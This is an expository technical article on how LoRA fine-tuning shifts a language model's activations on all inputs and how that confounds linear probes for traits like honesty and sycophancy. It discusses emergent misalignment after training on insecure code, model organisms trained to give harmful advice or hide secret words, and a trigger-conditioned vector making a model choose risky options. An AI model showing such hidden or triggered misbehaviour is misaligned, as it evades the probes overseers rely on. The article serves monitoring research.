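# How fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations, and how to read trait probes afterwards

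## Adapters, activations and trait probes

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, to give it a task, a tone or some specialist knowledge. Developers can do this with less computation by training an adapter, a small set of new parameters added to the model while its original weights stay frozen. Fine-tuning changes what the model writes and also changes its activations, the numbers it computes while producing the text. Researchers have begun to use these activations to estimate a model's character traits. They usually use a probe, a simple linear formula that converts the model's activations on some input into one score for a trait such as honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

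One reason to want such a probe is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned responses to selected evaluation questions 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

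Repeatedly questioning a model during fine-tuning to check whether a trait has changed takes a lot of compute, while running a probe takes little. But fine-tuning changes the model's activations on nearly every input, including inputs unrelated to the training data, so a probe built before fine-tuning can give a different score afterwards even if the trait has not changed.

### Activations and the residual stream

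A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture in question here, begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in models of the size that most of this research uses. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

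$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, which equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into probabilities for the next token.

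For probes, an activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position for a given input. Most probes use activations from the residual stream. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied models whose activations contain 3,584 numbers (Qwen2.5-Math-7B), 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B) or 5,120 (two larger Qwen2.5 models). No single entry has special standing, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for a trait in a direction, which is a particular weighted mix of all the entries.

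### What a LoRA adapter changes

What a layer has learned sits in its weight matrices. Take one such matrix $W$, with $n_{out}$ rows and $n_{in}$ columns, which turns an input $x$ into an output $Wx$. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of $W$ and of the model's other matrices, so the change to $W$ can be any matrix of the same shape. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts that change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left $W$ alone and added to it the product of two thin matrices, the only part that the training adjusts:

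$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{n_{out} \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times n_{in}}$$

The rank $r$ is far smaller than $n_{out}$ or $n_{in}$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the update. Short forms of the formula omit the scale and give $W + BA$. $A$ starts with random entries and $B$ with zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original before training, and every later difference between them comes from training.

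A square matrix of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has $16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096)$, or about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to store for each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank-4 adapters on only two kinds of attention matrix.

The adapter's contribution to the output, $BAx$, is always a mix of the $r$ columns of $B$, so one adapted matrix can change its output in at most $r$ independent directions. Low rank does not limit the size of the change, which depends on $\alpha/r$ and on the learned entries of $A$ and $B$. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters through fine-tuning with $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 64$, which multiplies $BA$ by four.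 LoRA also makes before-and-after comparisons convenient, because subtracting the update restores the original model.

### Two ways to build a probe

To find a direction for a trait, researchers compare activations with and without it. Nghiem and colleagues did so for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each they wrote five system prompts that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite, a system prompt being an instruction that precedes the user's message. For harmlessness, one prompt begins "You are a safe, responsible AI" and its counterpart begins "You have no safety constraints". They paired every system prompt with the same 30 questions, among them "Is it ever okay to lie?", and recorded the activation at the last input token, where the model is about to answer. That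 makes 150 activations per side. The trait direction is the difference between the two means, scaled to length one:

$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}$$

They took all seven directions from one layer per model. To choose the layer, they added candidate directions to the residual stream at several depths and looked for a layer where this changed the model's answers strongly but left them coherent. Directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy are also called persona vectors.

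Both sets of instructions are paired with the same questions, so the content of the questions largely cancels in the subtraction. Any other difference between the instructions remains, including their phrasing. When Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 prompts and rebuilt the directions, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the old ones (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The lowest was 0.65, for power-seeking in one model. A trait direction captures how a model's activations respond to certain instructions, so linking it to the model's behavior without those instructions requires separate evidence.

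A logistic probe starts from labelled examples instead. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests in which both classes contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" is a safe one). He recorded the activation for each request, rescaled every coordinate to a common spread, and fitted a logistic regression, whose score is $w \cdot x + b$ for a rescaled activation $x$. Logistic regression takes account of how individual examples scatter around the class averages as well as the averages themselves, so $w$ need not point from one average to the other, as a difference of means does. The offset $b$ sets the zero point so that a positive score means "more likely unsafe than safe". A difference of means has no such zero point, so using it to classify requests requires choosing a cut-off.

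### Readings and how they change

The score that a probe gives is its reading. For a trait direction the reading is a dot product, and so is its change when fine-tuning moves the activation on the same input from $h$ to $h + \Delta h$:

$$s = h \cdot d, \qquad \Delta s = \Delta h \cdot d$$

Suppose activations had only three entries, with a mean of $(5, 4, 5)$ under honest system prompts and $(1, 2, 1)$ under dishonest ones. The difference is $(4, 2, 4)$, and dividing it by its length, 6, gives $d = (\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$. The dot product with $d$ is 8 for the honest mean and 2 for the dishonest mean. For a neutral prompt with activation $(3, 3, 3)$, it is $2 + 1 + 2 = 5$, halfway between the two.

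Suppose fine-tuning moves that neutral activation to $(0, 3, 3)$. The change is $\Delta h = (-3, 0, 0)$, so $\Delta s = -2$ and the honesty reading falls from 5 to 3. If the activation had moved to $(0, 3, 6)$ instead, it would have moved further (4.2 units rather than 3), but the reading would have stayed at 5 because the probe measures only movement along $d$, and here $\Delta s = -2 + 0 + 2 = 0$.

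Every ten training steps, Nghiem and colleagues ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations and projected the average onto each trait direction. The prompts cover technical, ethical, emotional, casual and adversarial topics and never mention the traits. Typical activation length differs about eighty-fold between their models, so a fall of 2 in the projection is large in one model and negligible in another. They therefore divided each change by the original model's activation length before comparing models.

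### Classifying inputs and comparing models

Tsatsos instead used his probe to decide whether each request was unsafe. A few scores can illustrate the usual measures of how well a probe does this. Suppose a probe gives four positive examples (inputs that have the property) scores of 9, 7, 6 and 4, and four negative examples scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1.

The AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. There are 16 pairs here, and the positive example scores higher in all but one (4 against 5), so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. Chance would give 0.5. The AUC measures only ranking, so acting on a score also requires a threshold. A threshold of 5 flags three of the four positives and one of the four negatives, so the false-positive rate, the share of negatives that score at or above the threshold, is 25%.

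If every score rises by 2, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but two of the negatives now score 5 or more, which doubles the false-positive rate to 50%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes this pattern in practice. After model updates, the rankings held, but the false-positive rate drifted from the 5% that the threshold had been set to give.

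A uniform shift of this kind is more serious for a probe that compares models. Such a probe reports the average score before and after training, so adding 2 to every score adds 2 to the result. A high AUC doesn't rule out this error, because the AUC stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. Nghiem and colleagues trained a further model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from all seven trait changes together, rather than relying on a fall in any one trait, and they caution against treating the seven traits as separate behavioural probes. Their false-positive rates count safe checkpoints (saved stages of training) that raised an alarm, whereas those of a request classifier count safe requests that did.

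### When an honesty reading falls

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its customer-service transcripts, and the average honesty reading over a fixed set of neutral prompts drops from 5 to 3. The company used a frozen probe, fitted before fine-tuning and applied unchanged afterwards. The drop alone is weak evidence of dishonesty. In the runs by Nghiem and colleagues, movement along the main axis of change across the seven trait readings lowers the honesty reading along with several others. On two of their four models, training on ordinary maths problems moved the readings in almost the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, though less far.

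Drift is the change in activations on fixed inputs between the original and the adapted model. (The phrase "representational drift" comes from neuroscience, where, as Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, explain, it means gradual change in neural responses to the same stimulus.) For an input $x$, drift splits into two parts:

$$\Delta h(x) = c + e(x)$$

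The shared component $c$ is the mean drift over all the inputs, and the input-specific component $e(x)$ is the drift on $x$ minus $c$. Since $e(x)$ averages to zero over the inputs, the average reading changes by exactly $c \cdot d$. The shared component adds this same constant to every score, so only $e(x)$ can change their order.

Several things could lie behind the company's drop from 5 to 3.

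- Generic drift: comparable fine-tuning would have caused the same movement without any trait-relevant content. The transcripts taught the model short, polite answers, say, and the resulting shift happens to have a component along $d$.
- A real trait change: the transcripts show agents fobbing customers off, and the model has become less honest. Its answers should then show this without any help from the probe.
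- A probe that no longer reads the trait: the adapted model still represents honesty, but along another direction. A refitted probe, fitted anew on the adapted model's activations, would find it. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17° to 35° between base models and their fine-tuned successors, although his frozen probes still ranked requests about as well as before, so a rotation by itself does not establish this explanation.
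- A moved zero point: honest and dishonest inputs are as far apart as ever, but every reading has slid down by 2, and a 3 now means what a 5 used to mean.

These explanations can hold together. Generic drift is a cause of the movement, and it can produce either problem with the probe, a lost direction or a moved zero point. Targeted change is the part of a change that is due to the trait-relevant content of the training data. A matched benign control can distinguish it from generic drift. This control is a second fine-tuning run with the same prompts, recipe and data size, but with completions that lack that content. Generic drift can also involve a real change in the trait. If harmless transcripts would have made the model just as evasive, the honesty probe's reading is correct, but the company would be wrong to blame the agents' conduct.

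## Why a small weight update shifts activations on every input

A LoRA adapter trained on customer-service transcripts also changes the model's activations on physics questions and recipes, because the adapted model multiplies by $W'$ instead of $W$ at every token of every input. Some drift is therefore expected on every input. The drift is also similar from one input to the next, with a shared component $c$ that usually outweighs the input-specific component $e(x)$. This similarity arises mostly because the vectors that the weight matrices multiply have a large average.

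### What one adapted matrix adds

Write $\Delta W$ for the whole update $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, and $z$ for the vector that the matrix multiplies on some input. The adapter then adds $\Delta W z$ to the output. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $z$ over many inputs. Because matrix multiplication is linear,

$$\Delta W z = \Delta W \mu + \Delta W (z - \mu)$$

The term $\Delta W\mu$ doesn't contain $z$, so it is the same vector for every input. The term $\Delta W(z-\mu)$ varies with the input and averages to zero. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses this split to study what adapters learn, and proves that $\Delta W\mu$ is the only constant that leaves a remainder averaging to zero. This is the split $\Delta h(x) = c + e(x)$ applied to the output of a single matrix.

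The size of the constant push depends on $\mu$, as a small example shows. Suppose $z$ has two entries, and two inputs give $(10, 2)$ and $(10, -2)$, so $\mu = (10, 0)$. A rank-1 adapter takes the dot product of $z$ with one row, say $(0.3, 0.5)$, and multiplies a column $b$ by the result. The dot products are 4 and 2, so the adapter adds $4b$ on one input and $2b$ on the other, which is a constant push of $3b$ plus or minus $b$. The mean squared length of what it adds (its "energy") is 10 times the squared length of $b$, and the constant push accounts for 9 of the 10, even though the row puts more weight on the entry that varies than on the fixed one. If the two inputs instead gave $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, the same adapter would add $b$ and $-b$, with no constant push.

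### Why the average input is far from zero

The vectors inside a transformer tend to point the same way, a property called anisotropy. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) links it to a few coordinates with unusually large values. If the vectors pointed in all directions equally, $\mu$ would be close to zero and the constant push would nearly vanish.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the effect in two early language models. In most layers, the average cosine between two tokens was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa, and it exceeded 0.99 for tokens at the start of a text. For vectors of equal length, the average cosine between random pairs equals their mean's share of the energy, so on these figures the mean holds more than half. Newer models have the same outsized coordinates. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average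 Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a handful of them, 10 to 100 times the median, in every transformer it examines.

These measurements are of the residual stream, but a transformer rescales the stream before multiplying it by most of its weight matrices, which could shrink the large coordinates. Measurements from the adapted matrices themselves are therefore better evidence. In trained rank-8 adapters on 18 models, Gröger and colleagues found that the constant shift $\Delta W\mu$ accounted for 89% of the energy of $\Delta W z$ on average, with a median of 98%. Averages for individual models ranged from 82% to 93%.

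### Rank limits the outputs, not the inputs

A low-rank update limits the directions in which a matrix's output can change, but it affects almost every input. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), which covers image generators but uses the same algebra, states that the update has no effect on an input only when that input is orthogonal to the subspace the update responds to. For a typical LoRA matrix, the input's dot product with each of the $r$ rows of $A$ must be exactly zero.

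For a rank-16 adapter on a matrix with inputs of width 4,096, the inputs that get no response form a 4,080-dimensional space, but hardly any real input lies entirely inside it. Even a random vector has on average 16/4,096 of its squared length, about 0.4%, along the 16 rows of $A$, which corresponds to about 6% of its length. The adapter responds far more strongly to real inputs when the rows of $A$ have a component along $\mu$, since every input contains roughly the same amount of $\mu$.

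### How later layers turn a constant push into varied changes

If later layers ignored a push added to the residual stream, the drift would be one fixed vector from there on, and every trait reading taken downstream would move by a fixed amount. But later layers compute their outputs from the changed stream, and their response depends on what else is in it. To first order, a later computation $G$ responds to a small push $p$ by

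$$G(h(x) + p) - G(h(x)) \approx J_G(h(x))\,p$$

where $J_G(h(x))$, the matrix of $G$'s derivatives, depends on the input $x$. Three parts of a transformer make it do so.

Each block first normalizes the vector, dividing it by a scale computed over all its coordinates, so a push of fixed size shrinks by a different factor on different inputs. The outsized coordinates dominate that scale. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* points out that a small relative error in one of them therefore disturbs every other coordinate at the next step. A push that changes one of these coordinates would have the same effect.

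In attention, each token takes a weighted average of vectors called "values" from the tokens before it. The weights come from matching the token's "query" against those tokens' "keys". Gröger and colleagues work out the effect of adding a constant to the values, queries or keys. Adding the same vector to every value shifts the average by that vector on every input, because the weights sum to one. Adding a constant to the queries changes the weights by amounts that depend on which tokens are present.

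The feed-forward part of most current models contains gates, which multiply one set of numbers by another. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive its response to a small change $\Delta h$:

$$W_d\big[(\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u)\odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(a_g)\odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big]$$

Here $a_g = W_g h$ and $a_u = W_u h$ are two projections of $h$, $\phi$ is the gate's activation function, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. Even if $\Delta h$ is constant, its effect on the output can vary because $a_g$ and $a_u$ depend on the input. For example, if a shift raises a single unit's $a_u$ by 1 and leaves $a_g$ unchanged, the unit's output, $\phi(a_g)\,a_u$, rises by $\phi(a_g)$. The increase is 0 on an input that closes the gate and 2 on an input where $\phi(a_g) = 2$.

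Adding the same vector to every input can even produce behavior that looks conditional. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe options otherwise. They added the vector to the last token whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still chose correctly on nearly all unseen examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes the last token's queries so that they match the trigger when it is present. Restoring the original queries in all layers removed the effect, which supports this explanation. So a large input-specific component deep in a model doesn't prove that the adapter itself treats inputs differently.

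Propagation also spreads the drift over more directions than the adapter's rank suggests. Two matrices per layer write directly to the residual stream, so in a 28-layer model such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a rank-8 adapter on every matrix can write up to $28 \times 2 \times 8 = 448$ directions into it. The responses of the frozen layers can add more. In this sense, *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) is right that the change in activations can have an effective rank well above the adapter's rank $r$.

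How well can one vector summarize all this? Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, multiply an adapter by a strength $s$ and expand the activation around $s = 0$:

$$h(x, s) = h(x) + s\,g(x) + \text{remainder}$$

The remainder is at most proportional to $s^2$, so it matters little for weak adapters. The constant that best approximates $g(x)$ over a set of inputs, in the least-squares sense, is its average over that set. Kunda and colleagues bound the mean squared error of this approximation by $L^2Q^2/2$, where $L$ is the largest distance between two input activations in the set and $Q$ is an upper bound on how fast $g$ changes with the input activation. A narrow set of prompts has a small $L$ and will tend to make drift look more uniform than a broad set would, so any measurement of the shared component depends on the prompts used.

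### How much of the drift is shared

Gröger and colleagues measured this on a large scale. They trained rank-8 adapters on every weight matrix of 18 models from seven families, with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Seventeen of their benchmarks are tasks with labelled answers, such as yes/no questions, sentence completion and exam questions in medicine and law. The other nine are behaviors:

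- Four traits: answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic, or in bullet points.
- Three transformations: copying the input, returning its last word, or echoing it only under a certain condition.
- Two maps: a letter cipher and a lookup table, both arbitrary, so the model can learn them only from the fine-tuning data.

The traits concern style and persona, and none is honesty or sycophancy. For each trait, the original model answered 80 instructions under a system prompt asking for the trait, and the adapter was then trained to give the same answers without the prompt.

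Their "adaptation field" is the drift $\Delta h(x)$. Since $e(x)$ averages to zero, the cross term disappears when the squared length of $c + e(x)$ is averaged over inputs, and the energy divides exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\lVert \Delta h(x)\rVert^2 = \lVert c\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_x\lVert e(x)\rVert^2$$

The field share is $\lVert c\rVert^2$ divided by the left-hand side. On the tasks, the shared component accounted for 83% of the energy, and the drift on individual inputs had an average cosine of 0.91 with it. On the behaviors, the corresponding figures were 71% and 0.84. These measurements are from the last token of the input, where many trait probes also take their activations.

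The constant push accounted for 89% of the energy inside the adapted matrices, on both tasks and behaviors. Its share is lower in the residual stream, as one would expect if the frozen layers turn part of the push into input-specific change, although the first figure averages over matrices and the second over layers. The adapter also adds some variation of its own. On the tasks, the constant share stayed above 99% in the first tenth of the layers. In the last tenth, it fell to 92% for the query, key and value matrices and to between 84% and 87% for the other adapted matrices.

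### Which part produces the new behavior

A large component can still do nothing useful, so Gröger and colleagues also ran each adapted model with only one of the two parts. To keep only the shared part, they replaced the adapter's output at every matrix and token with the constant $\Delta W\mu$. To remove the shared part, they subtracted that constant from the output. In each case, they measured how much of the adapter's improvement over the original model remained.

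| Benchmarks | Gain kept with the shared part alone | Gain kept without the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| 2 maps | 74% | 26% |

The percentages in a row can add up to more than 100 because either part alone can produce much of the gain on the tasks. The 61% also depends on the method. Subtracting one mean at the last token and a separate one at earlier tokens left 84% of the gain, and deleting everything the adapter adds along the shared direction left 75%. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the shared component is nearly sufficient for task performance, but not that task performance depends on it.

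The case is stronger for the traits, where removing the shared part eliminates two-thirds of the gain. For three of the four traits, the main score counts words in common with a reference answer, so it could penalize a correct answer that uses different words. A program that identifies the language provides a cleaner check for French. By that measure, the model kept 99% of the gain with only the shared part and 16% without it.

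Mistral-7B is an exception to this pattern. Across the traits and transformations together, its adapter kept only 47% of its gain with the shared part alone and 18% with that part removed, so the gain seems to depend on both the shared part and the remainder.

"Constant" here means constant across inputs at a comparable position. When Gröger and colleagues computed $\mu$ over all the tokens of the prompt instead of the last one, the shared part kept only 55% of the gain on the traits. The best shift differs between tokens, so a probe that averages over a whole prompt will find a different $c$ from one that uses the last token. On six benchmarks in which the model writes out its answer, an adapter kept 83% of its gain when it was active only while the model read the input, and 12% when it was active only during the answer. A probe at the last input token therefore measures activations after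 most of the adapter's effect has occurred.

### Replacing the adapter with one vector per layer

If a constant shift is nearly enough, it should be possible to train one directly. Gröger and colleagues trained a single vector per layer, which the model adds to the residual stream at every token of every input. They call this a shift adapter. Its average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for the rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the original models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has 43,008 trained parameters and the LoRA has 9.2 million.

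The two methods also shift activations in related directions. The cosine between the trained shift and the LoRA's shared component averaged 0.64 across the tasks, which is far above chance in spaces with thousands of dimensions. The paper's interpretation, which it calls the "potentiality principle", is that the original model already has the ability and fine-tuning only moves it into a state where it uses that ability.

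The idea that a LoRA can act like a steering vector (a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behavior) is older. Wang and colleagues reached it while studying why a model trained to pick the safer of two options, without ever seeing the word "safe", may afterwards describe itself as cautious. They put a LoRA on one layer of Gemma 3 12B and collected the vectors it added on 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value, so they lay along nearly the same line but did not necessarily point the same way. Replacing the LoRA with the average of these vectors reproduced part of the generalization, but less reliably than the LoRA did. Vectors trained from scratch did as well as the LoRA or better, except in the trigger experiment.

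Those results came from one model, mostly with an adapter on one layer. In two of the four tasks, the researchers added the trained vector only at the code name of some hidden city or function, which is a long way from a push on every token. The 18-model study is a much broader test, and it also shows where the account stops working:

- Lookup tables eventually overload it. With 100 entries to memorize, the LoRA's shared part kept 76% of the gain. With 500 entries it kept 14%.
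- The original model must have the ability already. At an early stage in the pretraining of the model OLMo-2-7B, after 9 billion tokens, a LoRA could make it answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, but the shared part alone produced none. After 105 billion tokens, the shared part produced between 37 and 40.
- A constant can fall slightly short even for simple concepts. On AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can be made to bring up 500 different concepts, the shift adapter scored 0.87 and the LoRA 0.91.

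In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar gap in mathematical reasoning. Their trained vectors achieved most of the improvement of full fine-tuning, and LoRA usually achieved the rest.

### Low rank is not the cause

The shared shift doesn't seem to come from LoRA's low-rank constraint, although an adapter with only a few directions to write in might have to push every input's activations the same way. To test this, Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices without the constraint, on the traits and transformations. The updates had a median stable rank of 47 (a count of directions that gives less weight to weak ones) and improved the behaviors about as much as LoRA did. The shared part held 95% of the energy these updates added, compared with 90% for LoRA. Full fine-tuning gave a field share of 0.81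 on the tasks and a cosine of 0.90, almost the same as LoRA's 0.83 and 0.91.

The experiment also shows that a larger shared part isn't necessarily more important. Without the rank constraint, the shared part was larger, but by itself it kept 69% of the gain on the traits where LoRA's shared part kept 87%.

Gradient descent offers a reason why any kind of fine-tuning would behave this way. For a matrix $W$ that multiplies $z_i$ on training example $i$, the gradient is $\sum_i \delta_i z_i^\top$, where $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Splitting $z_i$ as before gives

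$$\sum_i \delta_i z_i^\top = \Big(\sum_i \delta_i\Big)\mu^\top + \sum_i \delta_i (z_i - \mu)^\top$$

When the examples all train the model toward a similar change, such as shorter and politer answers, the $\delta_i$ add up instead of cancelling. If $\mu$ is also large, the first term dominates, and each training step mostly changes how the matrix responds to what all inputs have in common, whatever the rank of the update.

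The drift aligns across inputs even without training. As a baseline, Gröger and colleagues tested a LoRA with random, untrained weights. On the tasks, the drift it caused had an average cosine of 0.84 with its own mean, compared with 0.91 for the trained adapter. On the behaviors, the figures were 0.66 and 0.84. A random matrix that multiplies vectors with a large common part produces outputs with a large common part, so much of the uniformity comes from the original model and the choice of inputs. The random adapters also produce more uniform drift on the tasks than on the behaviors, presumably because questions from one benchmark resemble each other more than general instructions do.

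Training determines the direction of the shift. The mean drift of the random adapters had a cosine of only 0.06 with the trained shift on the tasks and 0.07 on the behaviors. An adapter that has learned nothing would also move all inputs in much the same direction, so finding this uniform movement is very weak evidence about what an adapter has learned.

### A shared push can carry the trait

Subtracting the shared component before reading a trait probe would be a mistake, because the component may be part of the trait. Its presence on inputs of every kind doesn't show that it is a by-product of fine-tuning, since a disposition should be present on all of them too. A model that has learned to answer in French should do so for physics questions and recipes alike, and the simplest way to bring that about is to shift the activations in the same way on every input.

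The interventions on the traits support this, because removing the shared part mostly removed the new behavior too. Wang and colleagues also found signs of the trait in the added vectors themselves. They averaged the vectors added by an adapter trained on safe choices and checked which tokens the average would make more likely if converted directly into output. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions" and several words in other languages for lowering or reducing, as well as "clarinet", which is unexplained.

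The activation shifts that Gröger and colleagues trained for individual tasks were also task-specific. A shift adapter raised accuracy on its own task by an average of 12.4 percentage points. On the other 16 tasks, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, the same as a random vector of equal length. If the shift were merely a side effect of fine-tuning on any task, its benefit would not have been so specific to one task.

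Training the same trait does not always shift activations in the same direction. Shift adapters trained for one trait from different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 in one model and only 0.13 in another. The adapters produced the trait in both cases, so a probe that uses a fixed trait direction could detect the shift clearly in one run and barely in another.

In the customer-service example, the average honesty reading fell by 2, which means that $c \cdot d = -2$. The shared component can contain generic drift $g$ and targeted change $t$ together:

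$$c = g + t, \qquad c \cdot d = g \cdot d + t \cdot d$$

Subtracting $c$ from every activation would set the average change to zero whether or not the transcripts had made the model less honest. Looking only at $e(x)$ is no safer, because later layers turn part of a generic push into input-specific drift. It is also unclear how much of a real change in honesty would end up in $c$. Every training example for the French and pirate adapters showed the trait, but agents in real transcripts may mislead customers only occasionally, and a model trained on those transcripts could learn to do so only in similar situations. With one fine-tuned model, we can measure only the sum of $g$ and $t$, so estimating $g$ requires a matched benign control.

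## What changes in the representations and what persists

Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated inputs, and the shift often reveals what the training data was about. Some of this topic information may lie along a trait direction, so a probe for the trait can also respond to the topic. Much of the original model survives fine-tuning, including most of the directions researchers use to describe its activations.

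### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known peculiarity. Twenty had learned a false fact, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six gave harmful advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance and showed emergent misalignment. Six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. All were fine-tuned from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

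The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens. They subtracted one version's activations from the other's and averaged the differences over the samples. This gives one difference vector per position, which is the component of the drift shared across samples.

A method called Patchscope was used to turn a difference vector into words. The fine-tuned model was given a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated tokens ("man → man", "hello → hello"), and the activation at the last token was replaced with a scaled copy of the difference vector. The tokens the model predicted next were recorded. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top predictions included "stocks" and "investments". At the best of the five positions, a grader model judged between 20%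 and 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant to the training domain. Using either model's average activations instead of the difference vector gave far fewer relevant tokens. Three grader models agreed only moderately on individual tokens, but the gap appeared with all three.

The researchers also steered each fine-tuned model by adding a scaled copy of its difference vector at every token while it answered 20 everyday prompts. When they asked the steered finance model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began "Triple the risk to make returns?" They chose the largest scale at which the answers stayed coherent, so the steered answers show what the vector encodes but exaggerate the model's normal behavior.

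Minder and colleagues tested how much the trace reveals. They gave a GPT-5 agent the tokens and the steered answers, let it ask both models five questions, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to recover. The first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

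The trace is therefore most reliable as evidence of the training data's topic. This matters when attributing a changed reading, because the topic is specific to the training data but not relevant to the trait. If the finance model represents something like "investments" on every input, and the honesty direction happens to overlap with that representation, the honesty reading will change. Training on sound financial advice would presumably have left a similar trace.

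### Overfitting to a uniform dataset

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they ran both versions of a model side by side and restored the original activation along the difference vector only. With $h$ for the original activation, $h'$ for the fine-tuned one and $u$ for the difference vector scaled to length one, the fine-tuned model continued from

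$$h' - \big((h' - h)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

Removing the shift raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping there. Removing it lowered the loss on web text in two of the three, so the shift had been hurting predictions on that text. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the loss on web text rose slightly, but restoring the activation along arbitrary directions had a comparable effect.

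The trace also remains detectable when the comparison includes the much larger change from chat training. Developers make a chat model by training a base model, which has only learned to continue text, on conversations and instructions. For five false facts in each of two models, the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model, so the difference included all of the chat training. The trace was fainter, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly. Chat training alone left little or no readable trace, and fine-tuning on a moderately broad domain left a partial one.

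Experiments on narrow model organisms therefore probably overstate how much topic content will be in the activations a probe reads after more varied fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a company's customer-service transcripts would fall between these two cases, since the transcripts share a tone and setting but cover many different complaints.

### One translation across many personas

A similar pattern appears when a model plays different characters, although the evidence is thinner because it comes from a forum post with a small sample. The researchers had models from several families play between 48 and 200 roles, averaged the activations over the answers for each role, and measured how each average moved after narrow fine-tuning. The mean of these movements captured most of the total movement, and no role moved against it. If the roles had moved in independent random directions, the mean would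 have captured about 1%.

This translation appeared whether or not the model became misaligned. The roles also shifted together in one model that stayed aligned and coherent and in another that became incoherent but not misaligned. A large common shift is therefore poor evidence of misalignment. Within each model family, the more the assistant role's shift exceeded the typical role's, the more misaligned the model was. But each family had only three to five fine-tuned models, and only the Qwen family had enough for a significance test.

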